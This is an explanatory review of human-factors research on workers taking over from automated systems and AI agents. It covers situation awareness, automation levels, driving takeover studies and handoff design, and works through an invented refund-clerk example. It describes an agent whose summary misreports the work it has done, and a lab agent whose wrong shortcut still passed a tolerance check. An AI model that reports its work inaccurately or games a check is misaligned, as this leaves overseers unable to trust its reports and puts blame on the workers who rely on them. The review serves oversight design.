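# Taking over from AI agents and contesting their decisions at work: the human-factors evidence

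## Operators, agents and AI-made decisions about workers

Employers use automated systems both to do work and to judge workers. One program may issue refunds, sort invoices or steer a vehicle while a person stands by to finish the job if it stops. Another may count that person's errors, set her pay or end her contract. To take over competently or contest a decision effectively, she has to be able to work out what the system did, including what it based any decision on.

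An *operator* supervises an automated system, works alongside it or takes over from it. An *affected worker* is someone whose tasks, pay, record or job change because of an automated decision. An *AI-made decision* is any decision about a worker that a system makes alone or that a manager makes by relying mainly on the system's output. A warning letter that a manager signs after a glance at a dashboard therefore counts. One worker can be both an operator and an affected worker. A delivery driver is an operator when he takes over from a routing app that sends him down a closed road, and an affected worker if the same company's software suspends his account, which platforms call deactivation. CIEHF's *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* (2021), a white paper on AI in hospitals and clinics, includes both roles when it refers to people "using or affected by AI".

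Human-factors research, or ergonomics, studies how people perform with tools, machines and organisations, and how to design these to fit people. Its methods include simulator experiments, in which researchers make the automation fail on purpose and measure what the operator does; field observation of people at their ordinary work; and accident analysis, in which researchers use logs and testimony to trace the causes of a disaster.

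Much of the older evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms, where the automation followed fixed rules. An *agent*, by contrast, is software that chooses its own actions to carry out a task of several steps. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe agents as combining a large language model, which turns a goal stated in plain words into a plan, with a layer of tools, which carries out the plan in files, databases and websites. Either step can go wrong, and they call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the "goal-plan-execution gap". They argue that the user delegates discretion as well as labour, because the agent chooses which procedure to follow.

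An agent can produce an acceptable result by the wrong method, which matters to anyone who has to take over the work later. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent them all, and by luck the result fell within the permitted tolerance. The team discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

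### An invented example: forty refunds

In an invented example, a clerk at an online shop has to refund 40 customers. An agent working under her login starts the job but stops partway. Its summary lists 31 customers as refunded and 9 as remaining. The payment system's own log shows 33 payments to only 30 customers, because three were paid twice. The clerk trusts the summary and pays the 9. One customer now has no refund, three have too much, and a monitoring system that scores staff on accuracy counts all four errors against her.

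| | Payments | Customers with a refund | Customers without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | no figure | 31 | 9 |
| Ledger when the agent stops | 33 | 30 | 10 |
| Ledger after the clerk pays the 9 | 42 | 39 | 1 |

The *takeover* is the process by which the clerk assumes control of the job. It begins when she sees that the agent has stopped, and it takes longer than the click that opens the next case because she also has to find out where the work stands. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, a study of 22 agent systems, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) distinguish interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which she controls the task environment or some of the steps herself. They add that a good deal depends on what the system does with actions that are in progress or have just been completed. For example, a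 refund may have left the shop's account but not yet been confirmed, and a clerk who does not know about it may well send it again.

The *handoff* is the transfer of the unfinished task and the information needed to continue it. Here that information was the summary and its list of nine names. It was short and easy to act on, but it wrongly counted one customer as refunded and left out the double payments.

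*Reconstruction* means working out afterwards, from records and accounts, what the agent did and why the result came about. The clerk has the agent's account, which is its own report of its work. She may also have a trace, the list of steps, tool calls and stated reasons that the agent's software displays. The ledger is an event record, which comes from the payment system and so doesn't depend on the agent's account. By comparing the ledger with the original list of 40, she can find the four names in a few minutes. Finding the cause is harder, because an agent that retries a payment after a late confirmation leaves the same two lines in the ledger as an agent with a customer's name twice on its working list. The agent also used her login, so all 42 payments carry her name and only the times distinguish her work from the agent's.

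In an *override*, an operator replaces an automated decision with their own while the work goes on. The agent had wrongly counted the customer as refunded and closed his case. The clerk would have overridden the agent if she had noticed that the ledger showed no payment to him, reopened the case and paid him. She had the authority to do that herself because refunds were her job.

She has no such authority over the monitoring system's charge. To have it removed, she needs an *appeal*, a formal request to re-examine and reverse a decision. Her grounds are stronger for the three double payments, which were in the ledger before she took over the job, than for the missing refund. The refund error began with a false entry by the agent, but she could have caught it, and a reviewer might reasonably decide that checking the ledger was part of her task. If the reviewer found that the shop gave her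 no time to check the ledger, or no access to it, she would be less to blame. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people in her position, whom an organisation holds accountable for outcomes even though they can no longer see how the system reached them.

The practical question is whether the clerk can take over well, find out what happened, and get the charge reversed. She can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. She might reconstruct the whole run correctly and still lose her appeal because the person who reads it has no power to change the score, even where a law promises human review. She might also win without learning the cause, if the shop cancels the charge to save trouble.

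### Situation awareness and degrees of automation

To take over well, the clerk needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley, whose work from the late 1980s gave the field its usual definition, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The clerk perceives when she sees the 33 payments in the ledger. She understands when she realizes that they went to 30 customers, so ten people are still waiting. She anticipates when she sees that paying the nine on the list will leave one customer out, and that the double payments will turn up later under her name.

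A person can reach one level and fail at the next. Suppose the clerk does open the ledger, reads "33 payments", subtracts from 40 and concludes that seven customers remain. Her answer is further from the truth than the agent's figure of nine. She perceived the number correctly but misunderstood it, so access to the record did not help her.

Researchers measure situation awareness in different ways, which makes studies hard to compare. Some use Endsley's technique, in which they freeze a simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask the operator what was happening. Others infer it from what the operator does, such as following a wrong recommendation without opening the data that would have refuted it.

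How much the operator needs to find out depends partly on how much the automation was doing. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) observe that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Their model divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A machine can do more or less at each stage. In the refund job, software could fetch the 40 orders, work out what the shop owes on each, decide to pay, and send the money. The shop could also stop the automation after any of the first three steps and leave the rest to the clerk.

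A ten-step scale named after the engineer Thomas Sheridan, one of the model's three originators, divides the stage of choosing an action more finely. At the bottom, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer acts if the person approves, and one step higher it acts unless the person objects within a set time. Further up, the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. At the next step it informs her only if she asks, and at the one after that only if it decides to. At the top, it ignores her. The refund agent is in the upper part of the scale because it paid first and reported afterwards.

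The *degree of automation* combines the stages and the levels. A system has a higher degree if it does more within a stage or also covers later stages. This gives only a ranking, and some systems can't be ranked against each other, such as one that analyses everything and never acts and one that analyses a little and acts a little. Responding to a critique by David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the predictions differ from real-life observations. Agents probably add to the difficulty, because the same agent may only draft an answer in one case and send money in the next. The degree of automation is still a useful shorthand for comparing experiments, as long as nobody reads it as a measurement of a whole job.

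### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument about what automation leaves to people. It deals mainly with industrial process plants and takes some examples from aircraft. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to remove them, automates whatever he knows how to automate, and leaves the operator the tasks that he "cannot think how to automate". These tasks may not fit together, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. The operator is left mostly to watch the system and step in when it fails. Bainbridge argues that by removing the easy parts of the job, automation can make the difficult parts harder.

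Part of her argument is that physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent his time watching may have become a novice. Experienced operators change a plant's output smoothly, with few adjustments, while novices repeatedly overshoot and correct. An operator who has lost this skill cannot easily tell, when he takes over, whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. Takeovers also happen when something is wrong with the process, which is when he needs more skill than usual and a lighter load.

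Knowledge also fades without use. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so they do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to understand the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In that time they made predictions and decisions as well as taking in the readings. Someone who has to act as soon as they take over from automation has no time for this and must rely on minimal information.

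Monitoring is difficult even when the operator only has to watch and can call for help. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which indicate that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The human-factors design standard of the FAA, the United States aviation regulator, requires that users have meaningful tasks at every level of automation, because passive watching does not sustain awareness of the system's state.

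Bainbridge's deeper objection to monitoring was that an operator cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because firms install computers to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear what that judgement could rest on if the firm brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate. She called this "an impossible task". She also called the job "very boring but very responsible", which describes fairly well the position of a clerk whose accuracy score depends on an agent's payments.

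Bainbridge proposed modest remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. If a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace back through the decisions to find where the disagreement starts. Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

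Bainbridge based this argument on earlier studies and knowledge of industrial plants, and ran no experiment of her own to test it. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley judged Bainbridge's warnings still pertinent and added that AI brings new difficulties because it takes on cognitive tasks.

Bainbridge's account fits the refund clerk better in some respects than in others. Fine control and timing hardly matter in an office, and a batch of refunds does not become dangerous while she thinks. Bainbridge held that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, and with half an hour and the ledger, the clerk would probably find all four errors. But she was not there when the agent handled the first 30 customers, so she has no mental picture of the batch, and if she has not issued refunds by hand for a year, she may have forgotten that double payments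 happen at all. An hourly case target would add the time pressure that the work itself lacks. Only part of the agent's failure was obvious. Anyone could see that it had stopped, but the three double payments were in the ledger, which the summary gave her no reason to open.

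## Why people perform worse when they take over from automation

The clerk who takes over the refund job has what researchers call an *out-of-the-loop problem*. The loop is the cycle of checking the state of a task, deciding what to do, doing it and seeing the result. People who watch automation go through that cycle, or only hear about it afterwards, lose some of the awareness and skill they would have kept by doing the work. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, link the problem to aircraft accidents and report that it does more harm when a system fails than when it runs normally.

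An operator may be slow to notice a problem, and may then not understand the system well enough to fix it. Endsley's lecture slides on aviation list detection and understanding as separate difficulties. The refund clerk has trouble only with understanding.

### Four causes

Monitoring for a long time reduces *vigilance*, the ability to keep looking for something that rarely happens. With *complacency*, the operator stops checking because the automation has nearly always been right, so complacency tends to grow with the system's reliability. A rest break may restore the operator's vigilance, but it gives her no reason to doubt a system that hasn't failed for a year.

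Attention also drifts when little is happening. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, describes a 2014 simulator study in which Casner and Schooler asked 18 airline pilots about their thoughts. On uneventful flights, 21% of the thoughts the pilots reported had nothing to do with the task, compared with 7% when the flight did not go as planned. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that the findings for cars are mixed, with only some studies showing a marked increase in glances away from the road.

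Even an attentive observer may understand less than the person doing the work. Kaber and Endsley call the observer's role passive information processing, in which the operator follows the actions of another person or a computer and agrees or disagrees with them. Someone who has to choose an action must first work out what the situation requires, and tends to remember the answer. A clerk who issues 30 refunds by hand knows which orders were difficult, but she may not know this if an agent issues them, even if she watches every payment go out.

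Automation can also hide the signs of a fault. In the 1980s, a Boeing 747 nearly fell into the Pacific after one of its engines gradually lost power. The autopilot kept correcting for the loss, so the pilot did not notice it until the autopilot could no longer compensate and the aircraft dropped thousands of feet. At Detroit in 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off with the flaps and slats wrongly set. The warning system they were relying on had failed, and all but one of the people on board died. A warning system that has failed is as silent as one that has detected no problem, so the silence does not prompt anyone to check.

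More feedback may not help with every kind of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays that make the automation's activity visible. The displays helped operators when the automation controlled individual components, but the benefit did not reappear in a third experiment, where the automation controlled whole procedural actions. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution in extending the transparency principle to agent-like automation.

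The fourth cause is loss of skill, which develops over months or years. An operator who is alert, well informed and actively involved may still have forgotten how to do the job. In ordinary work all four causes occur together, so accident investigators can seldom say how much each one contributed.

### The navigation experiment of 1995

Laboratory experiments can partly separate the causes, as Endsley and Kiris did in one published in 1995. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions, and then made the system fail so that participants had to decide for themselves. They compared five levels of automation, which Gawron describes.

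| Level | Expert system | Person |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | Does nothing | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Suggests | Decides and acts |
| Consensual AI | Decides and acts | Has to agree |
| Monitored AI | Decides and acts | Can veto |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Does nothing |

The share of correct responses was highest under manual control and lowest under full automation. After the failure, participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely reason for the loss was the change from active to passive processing. That seems right for a laboratory study, where skills have little time to fade.

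The experiment is old, but it resembles office work more closely than much of the later research. Its participants had to make a decision, not steer or brake, and the harm was that they thought more slowly.

Kaber and Endsley reported a second experiment in 1997, with less clear results. Thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. They could never clear them all, so they needed a strategy for choosing which to let through. The computer could help watch the display, generate strategies, select one and carry it out, and the researchers combined these kinds of help into ten levels of automation. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation cut out three times, each time leaving the student to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen and asked the student what was happening.

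Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, treated levels of automation as a way to keep the operator involved, instead of giving each task wholly to the person or the machine. In their experiment, students dealt with the most boxes when the computer only helped carry out strategies they had chosen themselves. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated strategies together, perhaps because considering the computer's suggestions was extra work. But they let the most boxes through when they had no help.

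### More automation, worse failures?

Many researchers believe that a higher degree of automation improves results in routine work but worsens them when the automation fails. Christopher Wickens named this the *lumberjack effect*, because a taller tree falls harder. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested the idea by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning dispute how far the conclusion applies to complex work, but they call the criteria for choosing those experiments reasonable.

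Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by outcome, giving tied ranks where a difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. The averages were as follows.

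| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Of these results, the improvement in routine performance has the strongest evidence. The harm after a breakdown is statistically significant but less consistent. Five of the nine experiments found it, three found almost no relation, and one found the opposite. Five experiments found a loss of situation awareness, four found no effect, and two found a gain. The fall in workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

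The two experiments from Endsley's group gave conflicting results. In the 1995 navigation task, manual performance after the failure and awareness both fell as the degree of automation rose (tau = −0.84 for each). In the 1999 paper's control task, recovery had almost no relation to the degree of automation, while awareness (tau = +0.60) and workload (tau = +0.80) rose with it. People who have to work harder alongside a computer may understand more of what is happening, but two experiments cannot establish that.

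Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a point at which the harm becomes much greater, separating automation that only gathers and analyses information from automation that also chooses or carries out an action. In the six experiments that compared the two kinds, tau for routine performance rose to +0.68, and tau for manual performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action oneself helps to maintain awareness, and they recommend keeping people involved in decisions wherever a return to manual work matters.

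The −0.90 is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Judging by the meta-analysis's table, only two of the six experiments supplied a figure for manual performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. Two of those researchers also worked on the meta-analysis. Tau also measures how consistently one ranking follows another. It does not measure how many errors people made or how much time they lost, so a small harm would produce the same value as a large one if both were equally consistent.

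The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found no level below which automation improves routine work without making people worse at recovering from failures, so it did not support the common advice that a medium level of automation is best. A firm that automates more should expect its staff to become somewhat less able to take over, and has to decide whether the improvement in routine work is worth it. That depends a good deal on how often the system fails and how serious the failures are.

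### The dispute over control rooms

Students were the participants in all but four of the 18 experiments, and many of the tasks were simple. Nuclear control rooms, where trained crews run a complex plant together, are a harder test. Jamieson and Skraaning came to doubt the theory after long experience of such research. Their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*, lists simulator work on automation going back to 1997.

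Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the lumberjack effect directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Expert operators carried out realistic control tasks in a full control room simulator, and the effect did not appear.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued in their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the experiment had not tested the theory properly. Their objection is reasonable. According to the theory, more automation improves people's routine performance but costs them the ability to recover when it fails. If the extra automation did not change the operators' routine performance, the experiment could not show whether such a gain brings a loss. But the theory still has to explain why a higher degree of automation made so little difference to experts in a realistic setting.

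More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can predict performance in a control room from laboratory results. They share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from that. In 2024 they used several airline accidents to show how much messier a real failure can be than the clean breakdown of an experiment. Critics answered that methodological limits in the nuclear study made it weak evidence against the effect.

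Experts may avoid much of the problem for reasons that have little to do with the degree of automation. A control-room crew shares the work of monitoring, and its instruments show the state of the plant whether or not the automation is working. If these conditions explain the result, a person who works alone and sees only what the automation displays would not have the same protection.

Railway signalling is another realistic comparison. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe, 2015) found that workload fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruption. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. But the disruption was to the timetable. The automation still worked and could help signallers cope with late trains, so these results don't show how well they would perform if it failed.

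The laboratory evidence indicates that people risk performing worse when they take over from automation that was choosing the actions and then failed completely. It does not show that every increase in automation makes every kind of worker less able to recover.

### Hands on the wheel, and control of the car

The most precise measurements of takeover come from studies of driving. With partial automation, the driver must watch the road the whole time. With conditional automation, she may do something else but must respond when the car signals her to take over. *Takeover time* usually runs from that signal to her first deliberate action, such as braking or turning the wheel.

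Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of takeover time. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but study means ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Many of those studies used an urgent hazard. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control with no emergency, their times ranged from about two seconds to more than 25. A short takeover time may therefore reflect the urgency of the situation as much as the driver's readiness, because a driver who sees a stationary car ahead will brake before she has understood much else.

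Drivers can put their hands back on the wheel before they have worked out the traffic, their speed and why the car asked them to take over. The AI company TinyFish, in an article on human oversight of agents, describes a simulator study with 79 participants. Drivers who had been reading or watching video resumed control as fast as those who had been watching the road, but they then steered worse, straying 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane. Reaction times alone would not have shown any harm from the distraction. TinyFish doesn't name the researchers or give a date, so the exact figures need some caution.

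The same article cites a 2026 systematic review that distinguishes a driver's response time from the further time she needs to reach acceptable performance. The review estimates that the second period lasts two to three times as long as the first. A driver who reacts in three seconds would need another six to nine seconds to drive acceptably, so a system designed to allow only for her reaction would hand over control several seconds too late.

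The hazard a driver faces may affect her takeover more than her mental load does. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had 38 licensed drivers take over from automation six times each. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, or a stationary vehicle in the left lane. Before each takeover, the drivers had no other task, held a conversation, or did a memory task in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier.

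Azimi and colleagues timed the manoeuvre from the driver's first control input until the driver had cleared the hazard. Drivers with no other task took about 15 seconds to clear the pedestrian and under 9 to clear the stationary vehicle. Drivers also braked harder and varied their speed more for the pedestrian. Neither the conversation nor the memory task changed the duration by a statistically significant amount.

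That result does not show that distraction is harmless. The estimate for the memory task is so imprecise that the task could have lengthened or shortened the manoeuvre by more than two seconds. Both tasks used hearing and speech, so drivers could keep their eyes on the road, but Azimi and colleagues cite earlier research in which reading led to slower and less stable takeovers. Their measure also starts when the driver acts, so it excludes any delay before that. A longer manoeuvre is not necessarily worse, because a driver may need more time to deal safely with a person than with a parked car.

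Unexpectedly, the drivers reported less mental demand, effort and frustration after the memory task than after having nothing to do, and they rated their performance higher. Perhaps the task kept them alert, or driving felt easy once the task was over. Either way, an organisation may not learn much about how well operators performed by asking them whether a takeover went well.

Takeovers on vessels can take even longer. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites first experiments with highly automated inland vessels, in which takeovers could exceed 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. A survey about merchant ships suggests that recovering awareness can take minutes, partly because someone may have to walk to the controls. The paper also cites a study in which operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, and the outcome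 also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond. A person who supervises several AI agents could face a similar problem, because she has to remember which job she is looking at before she can start to understand it.

### Which skills fade

Later research on pilots partly confirms Bainbridge's warning that skill and knowledge fade without practice. Gawron describes a 2006 study by Young, Fanjoy and Suckow, in which instructors rated 110 professional pilots in simulated flight. Pilots who used automation checked their instruments less effectively and had weaker manual skills. But pilots who fly highly automated aircraft may also differ from others in training and experience, so automation may not have caused all of the difference.

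In a 2014 experiment, Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler varied the level of automation for 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had largely kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, but their cognitive skills had declined. They navigated less well with conventional radio beacons than with the flight management computer, and they were worse at recognising failures without automation.

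The two studies disagree about manual skill, and the second is small. But its distinction between manual and cognitive skills matters outside aviation. A pilot may keep the movements she learned thoroughly but lose the habit of asking where the aircraft is, what should happen next and whether a reading makes sense, and most office work consists of similar questions.

TinyFish cites a more recent warning from medicine, an observational study at four endoscopy centres where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After doctors had worked regularly with AI assistance, the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study could not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. Still, it observed doctors at work over time, so it could detect a loss of skill in judgement that an hour-long laboratory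 session could not.

### What carries over to an office

The measurements from driving, in seconds and centimetres, do not apply to work that can usually wait. The findings about vigilance apply only partly, because the clerk was probably doing other work rather than watching the agent. She may therefore be worse placed to take over than a driver, who has at least been in the car and can look up at the road.

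The clerk should lose understanding too, because people in the 1995 navigation task probably lost it when they stopped working out the situation for themselves, and the refund agent also does that work for her. The agent chooses and makes the payments itself, so it is well past the boundary at which Onnasch and colleagues found the greatest harm. She would probably know the batch better if the agent only worked out what the shop owed and she looked at each order before approving its payment, but probably not if she approved all 40 payments with one click.

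An employer should also measure a worker's response separately from her recovery. The time between the agent's alert and her first click is easy to record, but it shows only that she has responded, like a driver putting hands on the wheel. Better measures would be whether she can give the number of unpaid customers before she sends any money, and how many errors she makes in her first few cases after the takeover. If she clicked quickly but then missed a customer, only these measures would show that the takeover had gone badly.

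The control-room studies suggest how office workers might avoid the loss. A clerk who routinely opens the ledger and has handled enough refunds to recognise a double payment resembles an expert operator with independent instruments, and may recover well even when the process is highly automated. An employer could test this by stopping the agent partway through a practice batch and comparing clerks who regularly issue refunds by hand with clerks who no longer do.

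Time pressure may undo some of that advantage. Gawron reports a 1985 analysis by Harms-Ringdahl of Swedish accidents involving machines with control systems. A quarter of the accidents happened while someone was correcting a deviation, such as freeing stuck material. In Harms-Ringdahl's case studies, workers had to act quickly to keep production going, often made the correction themselves instead of waiting for someone better qualified, and had little information about the state of the machine. An hourly case target could put the clerk under similar pressure.

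## What a handoff must tell the person taking over

A clerk who stops halfway through a batch of refunds and returns after lunch remembers some of what she did, perhaps including which orders caused problems and which one she was about to pay. If she takes over from an agent instead, she has no such memories, so the handoff has to give her that information. Research on interruptions shows what people rely on when they return to their own work and how soon they lose it.

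### Memory for an interrupted task

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, treat a goal, such as the intention to pay a particular order next, as an ordinary memory that decays and competes with others. They reject the assumption, often made by psychologists, that people keep goals in a special memory store with the newest always on top. The most active goal at any moment directs what the person does. Someone who has lost her place in a batch of refunds may repeat a step and pay a customer twice, or skip one and not pay him at all.

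Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, give a simplified formula for how use and time affect a goal's activation:

activation = ln(n / √T)

Here *n* is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and *T* is the time in seconds since she formed it. If the clerk thinks of an order four times in four seconds, its activation is ln(4/2), or about 0.69. If a phone call then takes her mind off it for 32 seconds, *T* rises to 36 and the activation falls to ln(4/6), or about −0.41. If she formed a goal for the caller in the last four seconds of the call and has thought of it four times, its activation is 0.69, so she will pursue it instead of the order. Trafton and colleagues consider the formula reasonable only for periods of up to a few tens of seconds.

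A cue can restart the older goal. If the clerk associates the order with something on her screen, seeing that thing again adds to the goal's activation. The cue has to be there both when she leaves the task and when she returns. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people solving simple puzzles and found that changing the visual cues afterwards made it harder to resume. A clerk who leaves an agent to continue her batch could have the same difficulty if the list has been rearranged when she comes back.

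The *resumption lag* is the time between the end of an interruption and the person's first action in the original task, whether or not that action is useful. *Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004) measured it in 96 students who were planning supplies for simulated tanks and had to break off for 30 to 45 seconds to classify objects on a radar screen. Their lag averaged 3.8 seconds, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between actions. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found that longer and more demanding interruptions lengthened the lag.

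A warning before the interruption can help a little. In Altmann and Trafton's experiments, students had between two and eight seconds' warning, with their work either visible or blanked out. Keeping it visible made a statistically significant difference only with the eight-second warning. Trafton and colleagues compared an eight-second warning with none among 17 employees of a naval laboratory. Those who had the warning resumed faster in the first 20-minute session, but the others caught up with practice.

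The clerk has usually interrupted her own work to take over the agent's batch, and a moment to note her place before switching would help her resume her own work later. Cues cannot help her pick up the batch in the same way, because she never formed the agent's goals and so has no memory of them to retrieve.

### Replaying events or listing changes

An operator who returns to monitoring a process has a similar problem, because the process may have changed while she was away. She could watch a replay of what she missed or read a list of the changes. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared these aids in a simulation of naval air defence.

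The study's 35 participants watched a map of about 50 slow-moving aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft losing height or coming within 50 miles of their ship. Each 15-minute scenario contained about 36 changes. The screen went blank five times, for 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

St. John and colleagues assigned participants at random to one of five conditions:

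- The current map, with no other aid.
- A replay, at 20 times normal speed, of everything since the start of the last interruption.
- The same replay, with a red triangle appearing on each aircraft as it changed.
- Red triangles on the live map, with no replay.
- A table that listed the time of each change, the aircraft and what had changed. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map.

They reported average response times for three of the conditions, leaving out the time when the screen was blank.

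| Aid | Changes while the participant was watching | Changes during an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Current map only | 17 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Plain replay | 22 seconds | 32 seconds |
| List of changes | 1 second | 10 seconds |

Participants with the list missed no changes and made the fewest errors. Those with the plain replay reported only about half the changes. When St. John and colleagues analysed easy and difficult changes separately, participants responded more slowly with the plain replay than in any other condition, including the map alone.

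A replay shows every event, but the viewer still has to notice each one. People often miss a change when they are looking elsewhere or when something hides the moment it happens. Psychologists call this change blindness. Speeding up the replay does not remove this difficulty, and watching it takes time.

Showing where a change had happened was not enough either. Participants with triangles on the live map missed few changes but made more errors than any other group, because they could see which aircraft had changed but often had to guess how. The list showed both which aircraft had changed and how.

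Participants kept using the replay despite its poor results. They used the plain version more than 30 times per scenario, although there were only five interruptions, and as much in the last scenario as in the first. A company that judged a handoff display by how often staff opened it could easily keep a bad one.

The experiment had only about seven people for each aid, and Smallman had invented the list that performed best. The software detected the changes correctly, so the experiment didn't test how people cope with an incomplete list, such as the refund agent's summary.

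In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006) tried to design a better replay. Nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes and left the room six times to do another task for about two minutes. One group had no replay. A second group had a timeline of symbols and could click a symbol to see the map as it was at that event. A third group could also play the events between symbols as an animation. All the students, including those without a replay, had a written message history with critical events in red.

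Students with either kind of replay reported 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without. Recovery times did not differ significantly between the groups, but with so few students, only a very large difference would have been significant. Scott and colleagues also report that simple decisions were significantly more accurate with a replay, but their p-value of 0.102 is just above their lenient threshold of 0.1.

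When the change was obvious, students without a replay acted at once, while those with one usually read the symbols and messages first. When the situation was complex, the symbols prompted students to look into events they might have overlooked. Students who could jump straight to an event tended to recover faster than those with the animation, probably because the animation also showed the uneventful periods between events.

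Several students found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the symbols for threats and targets, which affected their mission, and used the drones' status changes only to complete a report for the researchers. Scott and colleagues therefore recommend showing only events that bear on the operator's goals. They also found that their display did too little to connect past events with the current state of the system. For the refund clerk, these findings suggest that a short list of payments, set against the 40 orders, would be better than a log of every page the agent opened.

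### Handoffs between people

A worker who takes over from a colleague can also ask questions. Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, studied handoffs at NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, a railway dispatch centre in the United States and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They drew on 422 hours of observation to look for 21 strategies, and found 19 of them in use in at least one setting.

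All the observed handoffs were face-to-face conversations, lasting from about a minute in ambulance dispatch to 15 minutes in the nuclear plants. Incoming workers raised topics as well as listening. They also looked at the system themselves. Nuclear operators, for example, reviewed the control panel's displays and alarms. In most of the settings, incoming workers read recent log entries before the conversation. These checks gave them something to compare with their colleague's account.

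At mission control, the outgoing controller also explained the team's position on possible changes of plan. One team thought an auxiliary power unit with a hydraulic leak should stay off while the shuttle returned to Earth. The incoming controller learned about both the leak and the team's view, and could defend that view if someone reopened the decision.

Workers in all four settings made it clear who was in charge. An ambulance dispatcher told an observer that it was "almost insulting" to plug in one's headphones before the outgoing dispatcher had handed over. Confusion about who is in charge can also cause trouble when a person takes over from software. If the refund agent could restart by itself while the clerk was working through the list, both might pay the same customer. The handoff should therefore confirm that the agent has stopped and cannot send more payments.

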